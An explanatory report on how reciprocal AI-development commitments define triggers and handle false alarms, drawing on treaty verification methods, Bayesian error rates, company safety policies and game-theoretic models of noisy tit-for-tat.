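# Triggers and False Alarms in Reciprocal AI Commitments

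## What a trigger is and how a false alarm arises

A reciprocal commitment is a promise of restraint that holds only while a named rival also shows restraint. States have exchanged such promises about weapons for decades, and calls in 2026 to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the idea to the training of advanced AI systems. Because the promise is conditional, neither side has to fear holding back while the other advances, but someone has to decide whether the rival is still keeping its promise. The trigger is the condition that releases a party from its promise, or starts some other response, once that party judges that the rival has met it.

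Suppose states A and B each agree to keep every AI training run below a fixed size as long as the other does too. A year later, A's analysts notice a new, undeclared building in B that draws 10 megawatts day and night. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI treaties, that is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI work. But a cryptocurrency mine, smelter, chip factory or large hospital campus could also draw that much around the clock. The power draw therefore does not show that the building is used for AI, and even if it is, the agreement may allow the work.

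### Training, inference and compute

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these parameters. The developer runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model, and the computer adjusts the parameters until the predictions improve. Training often takes more computing power than any other part of building a model, according to the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide for the US Congress. Inference is using a trained model on new inputs, as when a chatbot replies to a customer.

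Compute, or computation, is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats compute as both a stock and a flow. A limit on training usually applies to the stock, the total number of operations in the run. A power reading points to the flow, the number of operations the chips could be doing each second. A cluster that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second takes about 116 days to reach a total of 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and a cluster a tenth of that size takes a little over three years. So even if A knew that the building held AI chips, it would still need to know how long they had worked on a single job.

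For scale, the largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert report. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

Treaty designers concentrate on chips and data centres because little else about AI research is visible from outside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes them as the only input with a notable physical footprint. But the standard AI chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU), is used both to train models and to run them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A chip that ran models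 well but trained them badly would ease the problem. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) hope that manufacturers will design one, but judge that not all current inference chips, which are built to run models, are limited enough in training. Switching off all the chips would remove the doubt about their use, but would also end any critical services and economic value they supported.

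### The parts of a trigger

Whether A may respond to the building depends on six choices that a careful agreement would settle beforehand. The first is the restrained act, which is what B promised not to do. Here, that is training a model above the limit. The second is the indicator, an observable quantity or event from which A infers the act, since A cannot watch the act itself. Power draw is one candidate. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, lists others as signals for both countries to brake, including unusual increases in chip use and rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. The third is the threshold, the level at which A stops treating a reading as ordinary. The threshold is separate from the limit in the agreement. The limit may be 10²⁶ FLOP while the threshold is 10 undeclared megawatts, so A has to judge whether a reading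 above the threshold means that B has exceeded the limit.

Agreements can also differ in who judges whether a trigger has occurred. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Verifier" checking a "Prover", where the Verifier may be a government or a third party. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. Daley imagines a US-China agreement on large training runs in which a jointly governed technical secretariat compares records of chip use with other evidence.

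The judge also needs a standard of proof, the level of confidence at which a suspicion becomes a finding. Daley regards setting it as a political choice that technical evidence can narrow but never settle. His example is the test-ban negotiation of early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it could accept, rather than taking it from seismologists.

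The last part is the response. Baker and colleagues arrange the options by severity, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary shutdown of the suspect's clusters. In the most severe response, A gives up its own restraint. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of what should trigger a response to a violation for later research, so even a detailed catalogue of detection methods can leave out the decision those methods are meant to inform.

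### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm, or false positive, is a judgement that a rival has cheated when it has complied. The opposite error, judging that a cheating rival has complied, is a missed violation, or false negative.

A detector can raise a false alarm even when it is working properly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that reads a power meter outside the operator's control. It looks for a cycle that large training runs repeat about once a second, in which the chips compute together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. In simulated five-minute recordings, it found at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, and it raised a false alarm on 1% of recordings from data centres doing inference. But servers that only process incoming prompts may show a similar cycle under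 sustained load, as may servers running a company's model over a large batch of test questions. An operator doing exactly what it declared could then set off the alarm repeatedly. The 1% figure also comes from Kimpson and colleagues' own simulation of inference, which they have not checked against measured data, so it would hold at a real site only if the lawful work there resembled the simulation.

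A can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more real violations. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, describes a verification system by two probabilities: the chance of an accusation when the rival has violated (the hit probability) and the chance of an accusation when it has not (the false-alarm probability). Raising the threshold lowers both. A needs better evidence to reduce false alarms without missing more violations, because changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

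The table uses invented figures to show the trade-off. Of 10,000 reviews of a rival, 500 (5%) concern a violation and 9,500 concern compliance.

| Alarm threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 30% | 490 | 10 | 2,850 | 15% |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 450 | 50 | 950 | 32% |
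| High | 60% | 1% | 300 | 200 | 95 | 76% |

### What an alarm is worth

With the middle threshold, A catches 90% of violations, but only about one in three of its alarms is correct. Compliance is so much more common than cheating that a 10% error rate on the 9,500 innocent cases produces 950 false alarms, against 450 correct ones. The frequency of cheating before any alarm, here 5%, is called the base rate, and the share of correct alarms cannot be calculated from the detector's properties without it. O'Neill notes that in 1979, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown, the US intelligence community rated verification as "high confidence" if it could detect violations with a probability of 90% or more. The system in the middle row would have met that standard, but so would one that raised an alarm every time, because the scale took no account of false alarms.

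The calculation is easiest in odds. Before any alarm, the odds of cheating are 5 to 95. An alarm multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 90/10, or 9. This gives odds of 45 to 95, or a 32% probability of cheating. If a second indicator with the same rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's, A multiplies by 9 again and gets 405 to 95, or 81%. *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* (Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar Bayesian approach to the counts that inspectors make under nuclear treaties such as New START.

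Even a more accurate instrument can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. In the power-meter simulations, the detection rate was 96% and the false-alarm rate was 1%. At those rates, an alarm would be correct about 83% of the time if one declared inference site in twenty were secretly training, but only about 9% of the time if one in a thousand were. The same arithmetic lets reasonable people disagree over identical evidence. After one alarm from the indicator with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, an analyst who initially saw a 30% chance that B was cheating should raise that estimate to 79%, while a colleague who started at 1% should raise it to 8%. O'Neill argues that neither is being stubborn, provided that their starting estimates are based on real knowledge of the rival.

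The jump from 32% to 81% assumes that the indicators are independent, and they seldom are. One innocent cause can disturb several of them. A cryptocurrency mine that draws 10 megawatts must also shed 10 megawatts of heat, so both the utility's records and an infrared satellite image would mislead A. Two agencies may be relying on the same informant. An analyst who has already seen one alarm may read the next ambiguous sign as confirmation. Suppose that whenever B's lawful activity sets off the first indicator, there is a 50% chance that it also sets off the second. Two alarms then put the probability of cheating at 46%, and if the second indicator merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 32%. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, from features inside chips to interviews with staff. The layers do differ in how a cheater would have to defeat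 them, but for false alarms, what matters is whether an unusual but lawful workload would produce misleading signs in several layers at once.

Repeated reviews make a false alarm more likely. Suppose A reviews B's conduct ten times, each time with a 10% false-alarm rate, and B complies throughout. If errors are independent, the chance that every review comes back clean is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 65%. Errors that share a cause come in clusters, and the resulting run of false alarms looks like mounting proof of a violation. A power meter makes 288 five-minute recordings a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate per recording would yield about three false alarms a day from a single compliant site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the recordings and raise an alarm only when the accumulated evidence exceeds a much higher threshold. This method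 raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of compliance.

### When to respond

A probability does not settle what A should do, because the two errors may differ in cost. Let p be the probability that B has cheated, F the cost of responding to a false alarm, and M the cost of letting a violation pass. Responding carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and holding back carries one of p × M. A should respond when the loss from holding back is larger, which is to say when

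p > F / (F + M).

The fraction follows from O'Neill's general form of the rule, which gives a separate value to each of the four outcomes (B cheats or complies, A accuses or does not). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. One alarm, which puts the probability of cheating at 32%, is then not enough, but two independent alarms, which put it at 81%, are. If a missed violation is three times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 25% and a single alarm is enough. If a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a missed violation, the threshold is 90% and A should not accuse B even after two alarms. Each possible response has its own F. A mistaken request for clarification does very little harm, while a mistaken withdrawal may end the whole agreement, so the same evidence can justify requesting clarification but not withdrawing.

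The base rate of cheating depends on how good the verification is. A rival who knows that A will probably catch it has less reason to cheat, and A knows this. In one of O'Neill's worked examples, the observing state replaces a poor indicator (30% detection, 20% false alarms) with a better one (76% and 10%), and the probability of cheating falls from 53% to 12%. Because cheating is now so unlikely, an alarm from the better indicator should leave the observer only 50% confident that the rival cheated, compared with 63% for the poor one. The model is deliberately simple, with one side that only watches and another that only chooses whether to cheat. Even so, it suggests that a verification system should not be judged by how certain its alarms make people feel, since the observer is better off with the new indicator despite being less sure of each alarm.

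### The game behind the agreement

The harm these errors do depends on what the two sides want, which game theorists describe with two standard games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either restrains itself or defects, meaning it breaks cooperation. In the payoffs below, A's number comes first.

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

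Whatever B does, A scores more by defecting. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. In a single round the response rule makes no difference, because A gains by defecting even when its suspicion is wrong. False alarms matter when the game repeats. Cheating on a restrained rival gains 2 points once, but if the rival then abandons its own restraint, both sides get 1 point instead of 3 in every later round. The prospect of that loss can keep both sides honest, but a false alarm can cause the same lasting loss when nobody has cheated, because B knows that it complied and so sees A's response as defection.

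The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. In this game, each side prefers restraint to racing ahead if it is confident that the other will restrain itself too. Swapping the 5 and the 3 in the table produces a stag hunt. A then does best to restrain itself as long as it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B is doing the same. After a single alarm from the worked example, A puts that chance at 68%, and the agreement survives. After two independent alarms, A puts it at 19% and should race, even if both alarms were false.

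Wagman argues that holding back makes sense for either country only when it is confident enough that its rival is held back too. This is true in a stag hunt or a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma no amount of confidence would justify holding back. Which game the AI powers are in depends partly on what they expect from winning. Daley argues that a state that expects a lead in AI to bring a lasting and decisive advantage has little reason to accept monitoring while it is ahead, but that rivals who both expect the competition to continue may each value the warning that monitoring gives them.

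For AI, most of the quantities in these formulas are uncertain, and the evidence on them comes from very different sources. The wording of existing commitments shows which parts of a trigger companies and governments have defined and which they have left undefined. Researchers have used game theory and laboratory experiments to study how a mistaken accusation affects cooperation. Measurements of AI systems and verification research provide evidence on error rates. The history of arms control includes real cases of suspected cheating, and studies of misperception are relevant to how strongly each side suspects the other before an alarm, which no instrument measures.

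## What existing AI commitments say about rivals' conduct

Under a unilateral promise, a company restrains itself whatever others do. A promise is matched when a second company copies it, though neither has said it will stop if the other does. Only a conditional, or reciprocal, promise needs a trigger. Most AI safety pledges that companies announced in 2026 are unilateral or matched. Two company policies contain clauses that depend on what competitors do, and in both the company itself judges whether the condition is met.

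### Two company policies with opposite defaults

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it uses to decide how much protection a dangerous model needs. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated "High" in one of them if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open a new route. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. To do so, it must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

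An internal advisory group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. For evidence about rivals, the group reviews what they have deployed and any public information about their safeguards. A rival that built a Critical system and used it only in-house would meet the clause's condition, but this review might never find it. The public announcement, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a developer that "releases" such a system. OpenAI could also raise a false alarm if a rival keeps its safeguards secret so that attackers cannot study them, because OpenAI might wrongly conclude that the safeguards don't exist. The clause's demand for rigorous confirmation should make that less likely, but it sets no standard of proof.

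The duty to stay above the rival limits how far a single mistake can spread. Suppose two companies adopt the clause, both have safeguards worth 8 on an invented ten-point scale, and the first misreads the second's as 5 and drops to 6. If the second reads that 6 correctly, it may drop to 7, and the process stops there as long as both keep reading each other correctly. But if each keeps underrating the other by three points, the second sees the 6 as a 3 and may drop to 4, the first sees that 4 as a 1 and may drop to 2, and both keep weakening their safeguards while believing that they are the more careful one. Only OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise would then limit the decline.

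Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, more broadly criticizes the level of assurance that OpenAI's safeguards must reach, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If so, it is also hard to call a rival's safeguards "comparable", because the standard for comparison is vague. In a later document on its legal obligations, OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

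Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its policy in the other direction. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says that under earlier versions the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet, so it rewrote the policy in anticipation of rivals' conduct, not in response to it.

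Anthropic's policy now has two tiers. The company intends to carry out its own plans, such as the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons, regardless of what anyone else does. The policy also makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic commits to following only where it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

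Anthropic's commitment puts the burden of proof on the opposite side from OpenAI's. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a third developer has adequate safeguards. OpenAI cannot rigorously confirm that those safeguards are missing, so it leaves its own unchanged. Anthropic cannot be confident that they are in place, so its conditional commitment does not take effect. A rival that complied but could not prove it would therefore lose the benefit of Anthropic's promise, even if no one accused it of cheating.

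Wrongly trusting a rival is also risky. Anthropic's recommendations on protecting model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) would let developers under a credible common safety regime stop treating one another as threats. A company that wrongly believed a rival was part of such a regime would then be less well defended against that rival.

Another kind of trigger depends on how capable rivals are. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, pauses no longer apply if Anthropic believes that it does not lead its competitors. A rival could meet this condition by catching up, even if it copied every one of Anthropic's safeguards. The condition is also hard to judge from outside, because a competitor's best model may be unreleased.

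Anthropic is far more exact about its own systems than about its competitors. It will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles and such automation is probably one of the reasons. It defines competitive cost as within a factor of five. On rivals, it acknowledges that companies may differ greatly over what good risk assessment is, and it would prefer third parties to make such judgements for all frontier developers.

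How much version 3 changed is in dispute. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic insider who pushed for the revision, argues that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. On this account, the earlier promise was also conditional, though the condition was not prominent. The author accepts that readers could easily have taken the promise for a binding unilateral pledge, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A competitor that relied on the old pause commitment would have misjudged what Anthropic was bound to do, even though the relevant wording was public.

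### Pledges that no rival can release

According to Quartz, Anthropic called in June 2026 for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause frontier AI together. A public statement in July named the idea "pacing the frontier", and in September Anthropic's chief executive set out a three-step plan for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access; companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress; and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

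Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a great idea and promised within a day that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted only that "Dario is right", which is an endorsement but not a commitment. Altman's pledge matches Anthropic's, but he did not say that OpenAI would remove its evaluators if Anthropic removed its own. Neither company therefore needs to watch the other to know what it has promised.

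A rival clause would matter at the second step, since a limit on progress hurts a company more if its competitors ignore it. US antitrust law is also an obstacle to that step, and Amodei wants a narrow exemption so that competitors can legally discuss safety. Without one, a company that suspected a rival of breaking a shared limit might hesitate even to ask about it. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman answered that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. That is true of steps a company takes by itself, but it does not help two companies agree on a common limit.

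OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors oversees the other three layers. Every layer concerns a company's own conduct. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

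President Trump called the accord "morally binding", Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The outside auditor is the part of the accord that would help a rival judge whether Anthropic or Google is keeping its word, provided that the findings reach people outside the audited company.

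Amodei relies on example to spread safety practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This needs no trigger, because Anthropic does not threaten to withdraw anything. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company racing to stay ahead also pushes its rivals to race towards more powerful AI. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices.

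### A speed limit on self-improvement

The November essay rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and outlines a law instead. The most novel part is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation of models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. If every frontier company were under the same law, one company's breach would not release the others from their obligations, and the agency would deal with the offender. Such a law would replace reciprocal promises within a country, but it could not bind foreign rivals.

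Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) recounts in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Neither step explicitly depends on what competitors do. But the 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". The promise is unilateral if the frontier means Anthropic's own best model, but if it means the best model anywhere, a competitor could free Anthropic from the wait by publishing a stronger model first.

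*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much delay these measures would cause. The figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
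| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, however. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer inadequate almost beyond words.

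These estimates also bear on how much a company loses by trusting a rival. If a 14-day wait sets a company back about two weeks, a competitor that secretly ignored the same wait would gain roughly that much, and a missed violation would do little harm. That makes M small in the response rule p > F / (F + M), so a company should respond only when it is nearly certain. Amodei similarly argues that states give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." The longer waits Lifland wants would provide more safety but also give a cheater more to gain. Verification therefore matters least for the small steps that a company can take alone without falling far behind.

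### Between states

For the third step, Amodei ranks possible agreements with China and other adversaries by difficulty, ABC News reports. The most feasible would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Outsiders would probably also find it harder to detect a breach of a speed limit than a missing test. A model's release is public, so a missing test could come to light, but the date on which a company first used a model in its own research may exist only in that company's records. Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, but missiles are something the other side can try to count.

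No such agreement currently exists. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal three days after the accord, although Washington had already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Two proposals from outside the companies come closer to a conditional promise between states. In one, Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China's leadership seemed determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing. The commitment is reciprocal, but its trigger is an intention, which a state could only infer from ambiguous signs.

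*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on catastrophic AI risk. The treaty would halt dangerous advances in AI capability until development could proceed safely, while leaving current beneficial applications available. Unlike the company policies, it defines violations explicitly. This removes one source of dispute, because parties can check whether a state did something forbidden rather than argue over whether its safeguards were "comparable". The evidence of a violation could still be ambiguous, as with the power draw of the undeclared 10-megawatt building.

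The table compares the texts that companies have adopted with the waiting period that Amodei wants in law.

| Text | Rival conduct that changes the promise | Who judges | What follows | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Developing or releasing a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, with an internal advisory group | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must stay above the rival | What is "comparable", and how much evidence confirms a breach? |
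| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3 | Other relevant developers keeping to the industry-wide recommendations | Anthropic | Anthropic keeps to them too | Who is "relevant", and when is Anthropic "confident"? |
| Evaluator pledges by Amodei and Altman | None | Each company | Outside evaluators work inside each company | Would one company's withdrawal end the other's pledge? |
| White House Accord, as Mascellino reports it | None | Auditors and a board committee at each company | The company fixes the problems they find | What happens if a signatory does not? |
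| 14-day wait, as Häggström quotes it | None stated | Anthropic | A new model stays out of capability research for 14 days | Whose frontier counts? |
| Proposed legal wait, as Lifland quotes it | None, since the law would bind every frontier company | A government agency | A wait of 60 to 90 days, or longer | What is a "significantly" more capable model? |

### Whether voluntary promises can carry a trigger

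Katja Grace, writing on the AI Impacts blog, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Grace asks whether they could really not work out the verification and policing if they decided on a mutual pause. ABC News lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from Trump as obstacles. The wording of the policies suggests a smaller one too. Even the two companies that have written rival clauses have left the central terms to their own judgement, and neither policy shows how the company would apply those terms under commercial pressure.

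In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) considers voluntary evaluators the wrong tool. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf replies that banks admit them because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at an AI company, he argues, would work alongside far better-paid staff with the same skills, and many would end up applying for jobs there. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority held over it by METR, the evaluator Amodei names as an example.

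Amodei's proposals answer part of this. In the September essay, he asked governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's step. In the November one, he proposed writing evaluators into law and letting the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Karpf's deeper objection, that the industry should not shape its own regulation, would also apply to that law. For a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise, a company's power to revoke evaluators' access matters most, since the company could remove them just before breaking its promise. Their removal would at least be easier to see than a hidden training run, and a conditional agreement could name it as a separate trigger.

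## Tit-for-tat when moves are misread

The rival clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies rest on words such as "comparable" and "confident", which each company interprets for itself. Game theorists have studied a conditional promise, tit-for-tat, that leaves almost nothing to interpret. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the rule famous with two computer tournaments around 1980, in which it beat far more elaborate programs. But no player in those tournaments ever misread a move, and even rare misreadings undo much of what the rule achieves.

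### Why tit-for-tat won

Axelrod invited people to submit programs that would play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. As before, mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points, mutual defection earned each 1, and a lone defector got 5 while its victim got 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63, although the second group of entrants knew the first tournament's results. Matches in the second tournament lasted between 63 and 308 moves, and the players did not know the length beforehand, so none could plan a safe defection on the last move.

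A tit-for-tat player never outscores its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has, but it won on average score across matches. Cooperative programs gave it 3 points in every round, while a program that defected against it collected 5 points once and then 1 point a round until it cooperated again. Axelrod also thought it helped that the rule was simple enough for other players to understand.

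For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the surviving code 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, and a more complicated relative won 31%. The average program cooperated in 75% of its moves, so the field suited a rule that rewards cooperation. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed data from the first tournament and concluded that the rule's success depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the exact payoffs.

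### One misread move

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat. In round 1 both cooperate, but A misreads B's move as a defection. In round 2 A therefore defects, while B copies A's actual move and cooperates. In round 3 A copies B's cooperation and B copies A's defection. They keep swapping roles, so each alternates between scoring 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

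A second error is as likely to replace the alternation with mutual defection as it is to restore cooperation. In each round of the alternation, one player defects and the other cooperates. If the player who received the defection misreads it as cooperation, both cooperate in the next round. If the other player misreads the cooperation it received as defection, both defect until another error occurs.

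Let e be the small probability that a player misreads a move, the same for both players and in both directions. Let x, y and z be the long-run shares of rounds with mutual cooperation, one-sided defection and mutual defection. Play leaves mutual cooperation at a rate of 2e, since either player can make the error. It returns there from one-sided defection at a rate of e, since only one of the two possible errors restores cooperation. In the long run these flows balance, so 2e × x = e × y, which makes y twice x. By the same reasoning y is twice z. The shares are therefore a quarter, a half and a quarter. A is the defector in half of the one-sided rounds, so each of the four outcomes fills a quarter of the game, and the average payoff is

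(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

The error rate cancels out of the long-run average, so one misreading in a thousand moves leads to the same average as one in ten. This is why Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. The rate does determine how quickly the loss occurs. After n rounds of readings, the expected share of cooperative moves is ½ × (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ). If e is 1%, the share after ten readings is 91% and the expected payoff is 2.90. If e is 10%, the share falls to 55% and the payoff to 2.35. The middle-threshold indicator in the earlier table had a 10% error rate in both directions, so two states relying on it would suffer most of the eventual loss within ten reviews.

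### Forgiving some defections

Molander's remedy is generous tit-for-tat, in which a player always answers cooperation with cooperation but forgives a defection with a small probability q. Each forgiven defection ends a chain of retaliation, but if q is too high, the rival can defect and expect to be forgiven.

The payoffs fix how high q can go. Write T for the lone defector's payoff (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for the victim's payoff (0). A rival who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains T − R, or 2 points. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − q, which costs it R − S, or 3 points. Cheating does not pay if 3 × (1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most one third. A rival who defects in every round scores 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, and this average stays at or below 3 as long as q is at most one half. Both conditions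 must hold, so the limit is the smaller of the two:

q ≤ min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) uses the same figure and describes the rule as reciprocating only two thirds of defections. Two such players, each misreading 1% of moves, average about 2.98 points. When errors are more frequent, players can safely forgive less, because the errors already let some defections pass. At a 10% error rate, the safe level of forgiveness is about one fifth, and the average payoff is 2.73, still well above 2.25.

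In Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 evolutionary simulation, 100 rules started in equal numbers and the more successful ones spread. Near-constant defection seemed about to take over at first. A close relative of tit-for-tat then seemed about to do so, but generous tit-for-tat finally displaced them all. Strict retaliation helped clear out the defectors, after which generosity became an advantage.

A government would struggle to defend a policy of forgiving one suspected violation in three at random. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that random factors are unpopular in public policy making. A fixed rule is easier to defend but also easier to exploit. Under tit-for-two-tats, a player retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a rival who defects every other round never suffers retaliation and averages 4 points a round.

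Real indicators seldom make both kinds of error equally often. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, simulated rivalries like those in international security and trade, with noise that ran mainly in one direction. Positive noise, which makes a defection look like cooperation, helped forgiving players escape endless defection or out-of-step retaliation, but also exposed them to exploitation. The table shows both effects for two tit-for-tat players who use the three invented thresholds from the first section. The last column gives the expected net gain for a player who deliberately defects once and otherwise always cooperates.

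| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Missed violations | Long-run cooperation | Average payoff | Net gain from one defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 2% | 6% | 1.18 | −0.34 |
| Middle | 10% | 10% | 50% | 2.25 | −0.50 |
| High | 1% | 40% | 98% | 2.98 | +0.22 |

With the high threshold, two honest players almost never end up in conflict, because missing a violation has the same effect as forgiving it. But missing 40% of violations makes deliberate defection profitable. A defection gains about 2 points and raises the chance of retaliation from 1% to 60%, an expected loss of only 0.59 × 3 = 1.77 points. The low threshold deters cheating but makes honest players retaliate against each other almost constantly.

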